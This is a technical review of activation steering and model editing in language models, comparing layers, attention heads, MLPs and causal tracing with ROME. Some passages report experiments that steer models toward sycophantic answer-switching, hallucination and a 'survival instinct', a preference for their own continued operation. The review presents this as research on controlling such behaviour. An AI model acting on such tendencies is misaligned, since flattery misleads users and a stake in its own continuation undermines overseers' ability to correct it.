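In Raj's sweeps, the best layer depended more on the model family than on the behavior. The best layers were between depths 0.35 and 0.52 in the Llama and Mistral models, and between 0.63 and 0.70 in Qwen2.5. A researcher who used the depth of 0.42 from Llama 2 in Qwen2.5 would steer at layer 11, at least six layers too early.

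Within one model, the best layers for different behaviors were at most four layers apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer was 12 for myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later) and 16 for sycophancy. In Mistral, layer 13 was best for six of the seven behaviors. Some of these differences may be noise, since Raj chose the layer for corrigibility using only 68 questions, and the ranking of neighboring layers can easily change with so few.

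Aya Expanse is the biggest exception to the middle-layer rule. It has as many layers as Llama 3.1 8B, and the vectors for both models were made by subtracting average activations, yet the best layer for changing the language was 4 in Aya and 20 in Llama. Several analyses in *CLaS-Bench* found that language-specific information was concentrated in the later layers of both models, which in Aya is far from the best layer to intervene.

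The rule also limits what researchers test. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) swept layers 10 to 31 of three models because earlier work had found little effect outside that range. That range would have missed Aya's best layer. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested every single-layer method at layer 20 of both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, to match earlier studies. That layer is at depth 0.80 in the 2B model and 0.49 in the 9B model.

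### How the damage changes with depth

*CLaS-Bench* scores efficacy and damage separately. Efficacy is the share F of answers in the chosen language. For damage, another language model rates whether each answer is coherent and relevant, whatever its language, which gives a relevance score R. The combined score is their harmonic mean,

S = 2FR / (F + R),

which is low if either part is low.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the best strength for steering vectors made by subtracting averages depended on the layer. At early layers, a strength of alpha = 1 was enough for a combined score above 80%, and stronger steering severely damaged coherence. Later layers required more strength. Results with alpha = 5 peaked around layer 20, and the answers stayed relevant even under strong steering.

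The benchmark also covers vectors made in other ways. Probe vectors are the weights of a linear probe for the language. Principal component analysis (PCA) builds the push from the directions in which one language's activations vary most. The table gives both scores at the layer and strength that *CLaS-Bench* selected for each method:

| Model and vector | Layer (depth) | Alpha | In chosen language | Relevance |
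|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, average difference | 20 (0.65) | 5 | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, probe | 20 (0.65) | 5 | 34.0% | 85.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PCA | 4 (0.13) | 5 | 48.6% | 8.9% |
| Aya Expanse 8B, average difference | 4 (0.13) | 10 | 80.7% | 92.1% |
| Aya Expanse 8B, probe | 4 (0.13) | 5 | 8.6% | 93.8% |

In Llama, applying PCA vectors at layer 4 switched nearly half of the answers to the chosen language but made most answers useless. In Aya, applying average-difference vectors at the same layer and twice the strength left relevance at 92.1%. Intervening at an early layer therefore does not cause severe damage for every model and vector.

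*CLaS-Bench* attributes the stability of Llama's later layers to a more modular representation of language, which researchers can change without disturbing the rest. The results also fit a simpler explanation, and the experiment can't separate the two. For every method except the autoencoder and neuron ones, the benchmark scales the push to length 1 before multiplying it by alpha, so a push with alpha = 5 has the same length at every layer. In an early layer, where the stream is usually shorter, that push is larger relative to the stream.

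*Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that coherence collapsed when a model with 2 billion parameters was steered at layer 24, close to the output. In the paper's set-up, the push from a given coefficient is proportional to the length of the stream, which was about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients therefore pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24, and the paper attributes the collapse to this extra force. But the push was no larger relative to the stream, so something else about layer 24 probably contributed. Perhaps too few layers remained to turn an unusual activation into sensible text.

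Early layers looked fragile in a study that kept the length of the added vector fixed, while late layers looked fragile in one that scaled the vector with the size of the residual stream. The studies also used different models and vectors, but their different definitions of strength could explain much of the disagreement.

The same issue affects comparisons between models. *Patterns and Mechanisms* reports that Llama 70B reached the same peak effect as the 8B model, with less degradation at high strengths. Its curve of effect against strength looked like the 8B model's curve stretched along the strength axis. This would happen if the same alpha were a relatively smaller push in the larger model, so the result doesn't show that larger models are more robust to steering.

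In one experiment, Raj held relative strength constant by making each push one-fifth as long as the average stream, and tested seven depths from 0.25 to 0.75. Raj steered one behavior and measured how far each of the other six moved. For those six, the probability of the matching answer shifted by an average of 0.036 near depth 0.42 and by 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths. Steering also worked best at about that depth in three of the four models. Layers where steering has a stronger effect may also produce more side effects, but Raj doesn't report how far the steered behavior moved at each depth, so the ratio of effect to side effect is unknown.

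### Tests of general ability

Raj also tested general ability with MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene). A strength was acceptable only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within a set limit on all three tests. Four models, seven behaviors and two directions gave 56 cases.

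With a limit of one percentage point, no nonzero strength was both acceptable and useful in 32 of the 56 cases. Of the other 24, only nine kept both the behavioral gain and the accuracy on fresh questions. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 did. Raj acknowledges that some of the failures at the one-point limit may come from wide confidence intervals rather than real losses.

Passing these tests didn't guarantee that other abilities stayed intact. At the strengths chosen under the three-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points on average, though the test had only 64 questions and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6% on average. It tended to rise more when the push was larger relative to the stream, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

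All these figures come from the layers Raj had already chosen for their effect on behavior. This selection procedure could not pick a layer with slightly less effect and much less harm, and it doesn't show whether such a layer exists.

Yang and colleagues ran a broader set of tests on 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning. The tests covered language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Efficacy and side effects generally rose together as strength increased. No activation steering method beat a well-written prompt on efficacy without also causing more side effects. The single-layer methods all acted at layer 20, so these tests can't show how the side effects depend on the layer either. *Control Reinforcement Learning* compared depths and found more damage at early layers, but it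 used identical coefficients at each depth.

### Comparing layers at equal efficacy

A fairer sweep tunes alpha separately at each layer and then compares the damage at the same efficacy. The arithmetic for small pushes shows why this can change the ranking. The gain in the wanted behavior grows roughly in proportion to alpha, while damage measured as a shift in the output distribution grows with its square, as in the formula for KL divergence. Write

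gain ≈ a · alpha, damage ≈ b · alpha²,

where a and b depend on the layer. A sweep at one fixed alpha ranks layers by a alone. To reach a given gain G, a layer needs alpha = G/a, and the damage is then

b · G² / a².

The best layer at equal efficacy is therefore the one with the smallest b/a². This ranking doesn't depend on how researchers scale their vectors, because doubling the length of v doubles a and quadruples b, which leaves b/a² unchanged. But in a sweep at one fixed alpha, doubling the vector's length at a single layer could move that layer to first place.

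Here is an invented example with two layers of a model. The gain is the rise in the probability of the wanted answer, and the loss is the fall in an exam score.

| Invented example | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| alpha = 1 | gain 0.20, loss 4 points | gain 0.10, loss 0.5 points |
| alpha = 2 | gain 0.40, loss 16 points | gain 0.20, loss 2 points |

Layer 20 is better than layer 10 when the two are compared at equal gain or at equal damage. To gain 0.20, layer 10 loses 4 points and layer 20 loses only 2. If a loss of 4 points is acceptable, layer 20 can run at an alpha of about 2.8 and gain 0.28, compared with 0.20 for layer 10. Someone who sweeps the layers at alpha = 1 and measures only the gain would choose layer 10, because its effect at that alpha is twice as large.

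These formulas do not hold for larger pushes. The effect of steering levels off or reverses, and text can collapse abruptly, so one layer may be better for a mild change and another for a strong one. Some layers may never reach the wanted gain at any strength. A fair comparison therefore needs the whole curve of damage against efficacy at each layer. Judging by damage alone can also mislead, as results from Aya show. The probe vectors left relevance at 93.8%, slightly higher than the average-difference vectors did, but only because they hardly changed the output. They produced the chosen language in 8.6% of answers, and about 3% of the questions were already in that language.

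Hundia and colleagues came close to comparing layers at equal damage. For each behavior, they tried five steering strengths from 1 to 10 at each of 22 layers. For free-text answers, they kept a combination of layer and strength only if more than 28 of 32 responses were at least somewhat fluent. They then chose the strength with the highest behavior score at each layer. The fluency filter limits one kind of damage but doesn't make the damage equal across layers, and it would not exclude a model that still writes fluently but can no longer do arithmetic.

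Even with tuned steering strengths, the choice of layer sometimes mattered a great deal. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, with vectors built from the last token of the prompt, the behavior score was 0.28 without steering, 0.97 at the best layer, and 0.44 at a layer the researchers picked using a rule that avoids a full sweep. For corrigibility in the same model, the layer picked by the rule matched the best layer's score of 0.96. The *CLaS-Bench* results also suggest that tuning the strength can shrink the gap between layers. Early layers of Llama scored above 80% at alpha = 1, not far below the 84.5% at layer 20 with alpha = 5.

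Small differences between layers mean little in any of these sweeps. Hundia and colleagues used 50 test questions for each multiple-choice behavior, so an accuracy of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.06. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-Distribution Steering* that a strength suited to one prompt can be too weak or too strong for another, so even one alpha per layer is a compromise.

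### A poor vector can make a layer look bad

Hundia and colleagues built their free-text vectors in three ways. The first averaged the activations over all tokens of the response, and the second used only the last token of the response. The third used the last token of the prompt and compared system prompts that asked for the behavior with ones that asked for its opposite. Over five behaviors and three models, the best layer's score averaged 0.89 for the whole response, 0.71 for the last response token and 0.95 for the prompt token. Choosing the best of 22 layers often didn't make up for a poor vector. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, last-response-token vectors scored only 0.39 at their best layer, compared with 0.98 for vectors averaged over the response.

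In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found a similar gap within a single layer. They built on *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which steered models toward character traits such as sycophancy, and reused the layers that had worked best there. To compare methods at equal damage, they adjusted the steering strength until another model rated the text's coherence at 80 out of 100, then compared how strongly the answers showed the trait.

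In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector made by subtracting averages scored 49.8 for the trait at that level of coherence, and 30.2 when the coherence had to match that of ordinary prompting. Another vector, trained to reproduce the activation changes that a steering prompt causes, scored 89.0 at the same layer and a coherence of 80. Heyman and Vandeputte used the same search for a strength only to compare methods, but it would also work for comparing layers.

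A sweep therefore measures how well a particular kind of vector works at each layer. The results for trained vectors in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* also suggested this.

### Multiple-choice scores and free text

Most of the best layers in the table above come from multiple-choice questions, where steering needs to change only one token. In their multiple-choice tests, Hundia and colleagues added the vector only at the opening parenthesis before the answer letter, and they chose its strength by accuracy without checking fluency. A setting can therefore score best in this kind of sweep even if it would turn a longer answer into nonsense.

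A steering vector's effect on multiple-choice answers doesn't reliably predict its effect on free-text answers. In the multiple-choice tests of Panickssery and colleagues on the 13B model, the refusal vector raised the probability of refusing from 0.56 at a multiplier of −1 to 0.86 at 1, while the sycophancy vector had little effect. In free-text answers from the 7B model, sycophancy ratings on a ten-point scale rose from 0.26 at a multiplier of −1 to 0.58 at 0 and 1.26 at 1, while refusal ratings barely moved, at 4.60, 4.62 and 4.62. The difference in model size may explain part of this contrast.

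Raj used the same models and the same settings in both formats, which makes for a cleaner comparison. Another language model rated free-text answers from 0 to 4 for how much of the behavior they showed:

| Behavior | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering away from hallucination increased it as much as steering toward it did, although Raj had chosen the layer and strength for their performance on multiple-choice questions. No human raters checked these scores, so small differences, such as 2.62 versus 2.51, deserve little weight.

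If steering has little effect on free text at any layer, a vector built differently may still work. In Qwen3.5-9B, Hundia and colleagues raised the multiple-choice score for survival instinct (a preference for the model's own continued operation) from 0.48 to 0.80. In free text, vectors averaged over the response raised the score only from 0.39 to 0.45, even at the best layer, while vectors built from the last prompt token raised it from 0.41 to 0.99.

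Multiple-choice and free-text formats might also favor different layers, because adding a vector at a late layer and a single token position may change an answer letter but have little effect on the words after it. Testing this would require trying the same vector at the same layers in both formats, but Hundia and colleagues built new vectors for free text.

Free text also reveals failures that a single-letter answer can't. In 12 of Raj's 288 free-text comparisons, at least one answer had not ended after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1 8B, seven when it was steered away from refusal and five when it was steered toward hallucination.

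## Within a layer, does it matter whether one changes attention heads, MLPs or the residual stream?

The sweeps so far mostly added vectors to the residual stream. A researcher can instead change the output of one module before it is added to the stream. Several recent papers report that steering a few attention heads does less damage than steering the residual stream, but most of these comparisons change the vector or the steering strength as well as the site.

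### What each site allows

A head in Llama 2 7B computes an output o of 128 numbers, and a matrix W turns it into the 4,096 numbers that the head adds to the stream. Adding a vector θ to o gives

W(o + alpha θ) = W o + alpha W θ.

The second term is an ordinary addition to the residual stream, except that W θ has to lie in the 128-dimensional subspace that W can reach. If that subspace were randomly oriented, its best-aligned vector would typically have a cosine of √(128/4096), or about 0.18, with a given direction in the stream. To move the stream by one unit in that direction, the head would have to write a vector about 5.7 units long, mostly orthogonal to it. Trained heads aren't random, so some will match a wanted direction much better.

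Adding a constant vector to an MLP's output is also the same as adding it to the stream at that point. (Some models, such as Gemma 3, rescale each module's output before adding it, so there the match is only approximate.) Changing the MLP's weights can do something a constant vector can't. Let g be the widened vector inside the MLP and W_out the matrix that narrows it again. Adding the matrix u kᵀ to W_out changes the output from W_out g to

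W_out g + (k · g) u.

If k · g is close to 1 when the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower and close to 0 otherwise, the edit adds u only for prompts that mention the tower. The MLP then stores a new association between k and u. Some methods edit facts this way.

Attention is harder to edit this way than MLPs are. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), editing a single MLP unit worked on nearly every trial at moderate strength, at every depth through layer eight. Editing an attention channel required about eight times the strength and worked only at scattered depths. The paper's explanation is that attention averages values from many positions, which dilutes an edited value. Editing the query and key as well, so that the head attends to the right position, made the edits succeed.

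*MetaSteer* (2026) says the residual stream is the usual site because it is accessible at every layer, but that changing it affects many later computations at once, which limits specificity. However, a head's output is immediately added to the same stream, where every later module receives it, so choosing a head limits which vectors a researcher can add but not which later modules those vectors reach.

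### Inference-Time Intervention

The best-known method for steering heads comes from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They wanted LLaMA-7B to give more truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The method has four steps:

1. Pair each question with its true and false answers, which gives 5,918 pairs. Run each pair through the model and record the output of all 1,024 heads at the last token.
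2. Train a linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, and measure its accuracy on held-out pairs. Many heads were no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%.
3. Keep the K heads with the most accurate probes. Li and colleagues settled on 48.
4. For each of these heads, take the direction θ from the average false activation to the average true one. While the model writes, add alpha σ θ to the head's output at every token, where σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ.

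Because the shift is scaled by σ, the chosen strength of alpha = 15 moves each head by 15 of its own standard deviations. The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model that always replies "I have no comment" would be perfectly truthful but uninformative. KL divergence on ordinary web text measures how much steering changed the model's predictions in general.

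| Model | Score before | Score after | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 43.5% | 0.40 |
| Alpaca | 32.5% | 65.1% | 0.61 |
| Vicuna | 51.5% | 74.0% | 1.41 |

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. The heads and directions were found using only 5% of the questions for the LLaMA row and half of them for the other two rows. Putting example questions and answers in LLaMA's prompt scored 49.5%, higher than steering alone, and combining the two scored 51.4%.

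Li and colleagues also tested whether selecting heads helped. They used half of the questions and the best alpha for each version. Steering the selected heads scored 42.3% at a divergence of 0.27, while steering all the heads scored 35.4% at a divergence of 0.08. By the small-push arithmetic used above to compare layers, steering all the heads would need a divergence of about 0.46 to match the selected heads, but it didn't match them at any strength they tried.

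Inference-Time Intervention adds one constant vector per layer, between the attention module and the MLP, no matter how many heads it covers. It therefore steers the residual stream at several layers, using probes to choose which heads contribute to each layer's vector.

### Random heads can work as well

The method's success seems to show that the selected heads encode truthfulness. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this inference on Alpaca-7B in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They first compared 16 heads chosen by probes with 16 random sets of 16 heads. With vectors made by Li and colleagues' procedure, the heads chosen by probes improved truthfulness far more, and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect.

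That comparison is flawed because the probe and the vector both come from the same activations. Where a probe can't separate true answers from false ones, the difference between the averages is mostly noise. Random heads might therefore fail because the method finds poor vectors there, even if better ones exist. To find out whether the heads or the method were at fault, Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads.

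They did this by training. For a question with a truthful answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻, let π₀ be the original model's probability for an answer and π the edited model's. Training minimizes

(log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] − 1/(2τ))².

This loss, known as IPO, raises the probability of the truthful answer relative to the false one, up to a target set by τ. At τ = 0.5 the target is 1, which means multiplying the odds of the truthful answer over the false one by about 2.7.

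To confine the edit to chosen heads, Wang and Veitch gave it the form

new stream = old stream + (a · o) W b,

where o now holds the outputs of all 32 heads in a layer and W is the layer's full output matrix. The vector b plays the role of the steering vector, and a · o sets its strength for each input. Training adjusts a and b, with b fixed at zero for every head outside the chosen set.

Editing all the heads in this way gave a nearly perfect combination of truthfulness and informativeness. Editing only the 16 probed heads did about as well. Editing 16 random heads often worked just as well, even though these heads had looked useless with the simpler vectors, so the success of the probed heads is weak evidence that truthfulness resides in them. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these edits worked as well as editing the whole model, and none of those five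 heads had a high probe accuracy.

A successful edit at a head is evidence that a concept resides there only to the extent that edits elsewhere would fail. Edits to random sets of 16 heads succeeded so often that success is almost no evidence of where the concept resides. Success at a single head is somewhat informative, since edits to 19 of the 24 single heads failed. If truthfulness resided in exactly one of the 1,024 heads and an edit there were certain to work, a successful edit would make a given head about five times as likely to be that one, raising the probability from 0.1% to about 0.5%.

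In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, the ICLR Blogposts version of the paper, Wang and Veitch discuss what would count as better evidence. The strictest standard is to show that a location is unique or at least necessary. They see no useful sense of localization in which a random location does equally well.

The test covers only one concept in one older model, and it measures damage mainly by whether answers stay informative. Its restriction applies to b but not to a, so the strength of an edit at a random head can depend on what other heads in its layer compute, possibly including some that do encode truthfulness. The probed heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. Someone who wants a vector that takes little compute and no training still has reason to choose heads by probe accuracy, as *IDEEA* (2026) does, because averaging produces better vectors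 at those heads.

Even a highly effective intervention may bypass the representation that the model itself uses. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a 16-dimensional subspace in which a model kept the current state of a step-by-step computation. Overwriting the state there produced the intended next step in 80% of cases, compared with 64% for a steering vector. The steering vector's change to the residual stream was 2.2 times as long as the overwrite's, but at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in that subspace.

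Locating the layers responsible for a behaviour may also not be enough to steer it. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied cases where a model writes a wrong plus or minus sign in otherwise correct mathematics. They traced the sign to MLPs in the last quarter of five models, and no single attention head could account for it. Subtracting a "sign direction" from the residual stream corrected 13 of 14 held-out errors of one type in Llama-3.3-70B. It corrected almost none in Phi-4, where the responsible layers were just as easy to locate. Phi-4 writes the sign redundantly across about 15 layers and by a much larger margin, so removing one direction doesn't flip it.

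### Comparing the sites on one task

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, compared sites on a single form of sycophancy. A model answers a TruthfulQA question correctly, the user expresses doubt, and the model switches to a wrong answer. They trained linear probes on heads, MLPs and the residual stream, then steered against the direction that each probe had found. The table shows how often initially correct answers became wrong:

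| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| MLP, random direction | 42.6% | 44.7% |

Only steering the heads gave a clear improvement in both models, and accuracy on the first answer stayed within about two and a half points of the original. In Llama, steering the MLPs or the residual stream gave modest improvements, but random directions improved results just as much. Probe accuracy didn't predict how well steering worked. In Gemma, the best residual stream probe was 99.6% accurate and the best MLP probe 97.3%, but steering with probe directions at those sites did little.

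The comparison wasn't quite even, because Genadi and colleagues searched over both the steering strength and the number of heads, and the selected heads could come from many layers. For the residual stream and the MLPs, they mostly steered one layer at a time. Steering several MLP layers at once didn't help. At a fixed strength, steering four of them in Llama cut first-answer accuracy from 51.8% to 41.5%. The experiment also tested random directions but omitted Wang and Veitch's most important control, which is to steer random heads with well-fitted vectors.

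Which component works best can also depend on how strongly one steers. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) steered a small Gemma model as it wrote software tests. Changing MLP outputs was effective at moderate strengths, while attention outputs could be changed more strongly before quality collapsed.

### Less damage, or only a smaller push?

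Alpha isn't comparable between modules, just as it isn't between layers, so tolerating a larger alpha isn't an advantage in itself. In one model in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the attention output had a length of 0.79 and the residual stream 22.0, so a push of the same relative size was about 28 times as long in the stream. When the researchers matched the absolute size and kept the direction fixed, the two sites behaved alike, as expected from the arithmetic.

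Figures from Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, show that low damage can be misleading. They compared several methods on TruthfulQA using Li and colleagues' combined score. They measured distortion as the Jensen-Shannon divergence (a symmetric variant of KL divergence) between the steered and unsteered predictions.

| Site and method | Qwen3-4B score | Distortion | Llama 3.1 8B score | Distortion |
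|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 67.5% | – | 73.7% | – |
| Heads, fixed vectors | 67.8% | 0.010 | 74.2% | 0.033 |
| Residual stream, fixed vector | 69.1% | 0.107 | 75.7% | 0.064 |
| Queries, fixed vectors | 70.8% | 0.031 | 78.7% | 0.082 |
| Queries, optimized for each input | 74.1% | 0.002 | 79.3% | 0.001 |

In Qwen, steering heads caused a tenth of the distortion of steering the residual stream, but it raised the score by only 0.3 points, or two or three of the 817 questions. By the same small-push arithmetic, steering heads enough to match the residual stream's gain would cause a distortion of roughly 0.32, three times the residual stream's. A gain this small is too noisy to show which site distorts the model less for the same gain. In the last two rows, the researchers made the change in the same place but computed it differently, and the distortion fell by a factor of more than ten.

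Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) make a fairer comparison in *Steering at the Source*. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B toward or away from six personas, such as humorous or sycophantic, and tried many strengths at each site. For each site, they then averaged the best trait scores achieved with coherence of at least 80 out of 100. This measure doesn't favor a site just because a given alpha has less effect there, since alpha can be raised to compensate. The attention heads did need a larger alpha, up to 14 compared with 10 at the other sites.

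Steering just three heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. For adding humor in Qwen, steering the heads scored 60.7, compared with 28.9 for the whole attention output, 29.6 for the residual stream just after attention, and 17.8 for the residual stream after the MLP. So at equal coherence, narrower steering can produce more of the wanted effect. However, the comparison may favor attention steering, because Izawa and colleagues chose the layer for its response to steering the attention output. In Llama they used layer 14, while the earlier work on persona vectors had recommended layer 16 for the residual stream.

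The advantage probably comes from the vector, not from where it is added. Adding a vector to the attention output is the same operation as adding it to the residual stream just after attention. Yet when Izawa and colleagues amplified hallucination in Llama, these two sites scored 36.3 and 56.3. Only the vectors differed, since each was computed from its own site's activations. The same reasoning applies to heads. The attention output is the sum of the heads' contributions, so the average difference in the attention output is the sum of the average differences in the heads. Steering three heads therefore means adding only three terms of that sum at the same point.

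If the dropped terms are mostly noise, the remaining vector is cleaner, which fits Izawa and colleagues' hypothesis that residual stream vectors contain irrelevant information. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) also supports this hypothesis, with an experiment that tried to turn a model's internal representation of its next operation into a description in words. Whole residual states often produced broken loops of one to three tokens, while 122 selected heads worked better. But a projection built from those heads' weights could recover the goal directly from the residual stream, so the stream already contained the information and the heads served to filter it.

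Izawa and colleagues also have better evidence than successful steering that their high-scoring heads matter. They prompted Qwen to adopt a persona and set the outputs of those heads to zero in three layers. This sharply reduced the trait, while removing random heads did not. The experiment tests whether the model needs the heads to express the trait, which Wang and Veitch did not test for their random heads.

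Narrow steering still did some damage that the coherence score did not reflect. When Izawa and colleagues amplified harmful personas, steering the heads sometimes reduced accuracy on MMLU and on an instruction-following test more than steering the residual stream did. In larger models, the relevant heads were spread over several layers, so steering three heads in one layer may not be enough.

### Queries, values and sparse features

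Unlike adding a vector to a head's output, changing its queries only changes how much the head draws on each earlier token, so the output remains a weighted average of the existing values. *DISCO* (2025) steers queries and values separately. Steering the residual stream before an attention module changes both together, and the values deteriorated first, which limited how strongly one could steer the queries. With separate strengths, *DISCO* could steer the queries much more strongly, and steering scores rose.

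Changing hidden states and changing attention can fail in different ways. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) compared adding vectors to hidden states with increasing a model's attention to its instructions. Strong vectors made the text repetitive or nonsensical. The attention methods kept the text fluent, but one of them made the answers irrelevant, which a test of fluency alone would miss.

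A sparse autoencoder feature is a direction within a site, so intervening on one can be narrow even in the residual stream. *AxBench* (2025) found that simple baselines steered better than these features did. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut this result. When they used labeled examples to select and name the features, steering came close to the benchmark's fine-tuning reference, so much of the earlier shortfall may have come from choosing the wrong features.

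Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas isolate what sparse features add by using the same optimization on the same queries with and without an autoencoder. The task was to plan a short, safe or long path through a grid of walls:

| Qwen3-4B, site and method | Success (short / safe / long) | Invalid paths (short / safe / long) |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, fixed vector | 53.9% / 4.2% / 5.6% | 38.8% / 39.6% / 19.9% |
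| Heads, fixed vectors | 32.9% / 9.2% / 6.5% | 57.8% / 18.3% / 19.2% |
| Queries, optimized | 54.0% / 14.8% / 7.8% | 26.7% / 23.5% / 24.7% |
| Queries, optimized with sparse features | 55.5% / 15.2% / 8.4% | 21.0% / 20.1% / 21.6% |

The autoencoder raised success by at most 1.5 points and reduced invalid paths by about three to six points. Changing attention heads worked less well than changing the residual stream on short paths but better on safe ones, so neither site was consistently better, even within one task and model.

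Steering with sparse features can still have large side effects. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), steering Llama-8B toward an educational style with an automatic feature-steering method cut the model's MMLU accuracy from 66.1% to 24.7%, about chance for four-option questions. The 70-billion-parameter model showed a similar but milder pattern. The paper attributes the losses mainly to how the method changes activations rather than to the target behaviors.

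## Does causal tracing show which layer to edit in a language model?

A layer sweep would be unnecessary if examining the unedited model were enough to identify the best layer to edit. Researchers have tested this approach most thoroughly on facts, such as which city a landmark is in. They locate a fact with causal tracing, rewrite some MLP weights, and check whether edits work better at the layers where they located the fact.

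### How causal tracing works

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find the activations that matter when a model recalls a fact. It takes three runs of one prompt, for example "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. In the clean run, the researcher saves every activation and records the probability of the correct answer, "Seattle".
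2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. The model loses much of the information about which landmark the prompt names, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher overwrites one activation, at one layer and token position, with its value from the clean run. The later layers then run as usual.

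If restoring a single activation makes the model answer "Seattle" again, that activation carries enough information about the landmark for the later layers to produce the answer. Repeating the third run for every layer and token position shows where the information is.

Some facts lose more probability than others in the corrupted run, so researchers often divide the recovery by the loss:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted).

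A tracing effect of 0 means restoring the activation did not change the probability, and 1 means it brought back the original probability. For the Space Needle prompt, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring some activation raised the corrupted-run probability to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.461 / 0.922, or 0.5.

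One MLP adds little to the residual stream, so researchers usually restore the MLP outputs of several neighboring layers together. Hase and colleagues used windows of five layers, so the effect they report "at layer 6" comes from restoring layers 4 to 8 together. They also found that with narrower windows, the effect for many facts peaked closer to the first or last layer, mainly because a window is cut short at the ends of the network. The layer where a fact seems to be stored therefore depends partly on the width of the window.

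Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Activations at the end of the prompt also had large effects in the last layers, as expected just before the model answers.

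Meng et al. (2022) then restored early activations at the subject's last token while holding the MLPs there to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped recover the correct answer, so the restored information must have been acting through later MLPs. Holding attention to its corrupted outputs did not remove the effect in this way. They inferred that MLPs in the middle layers look up a subject's properties at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the relevant property to the end of the prompt.

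### From a trace to a weight edit

Meng and colleagues tested this account by changing weights at the site they had found. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), edits an MLP's output matrix W as described earlier, so that the MLP stores a new key-value association. The key is the widened vector at the subject's last token, and the value is the vector the MLP then adds to the residual stream.

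To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes a key k* for the Space Needle by averaging the widened vector over about 50 short random texts that end with the name. It then uses gradient descent to find a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the landmark remains a tower. Finally, ROME changes the weights:

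W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The added matrix is rank-one, meaning that it is a column vector times a row vector, as *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains. Multiplying W' by k* gives exactly v*. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia, summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text and limits the damage to other memories.

For example, suppose keys have two entries, k* = (1, 1), and ordinary text uses the first entry more heavily, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1). For an unrelated key (1, 0), the output changes by 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%, of the full correction v* − Wk*. Without C, it would change by 50%. The drawback is that the output for (0, 1), a key that is rarer in ordinary text, changes by 80% of the correction instead of 50%.

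A prompt that describes the tower without naming it gives the MLP a different key, so the model may well answer as if it had not been edited.

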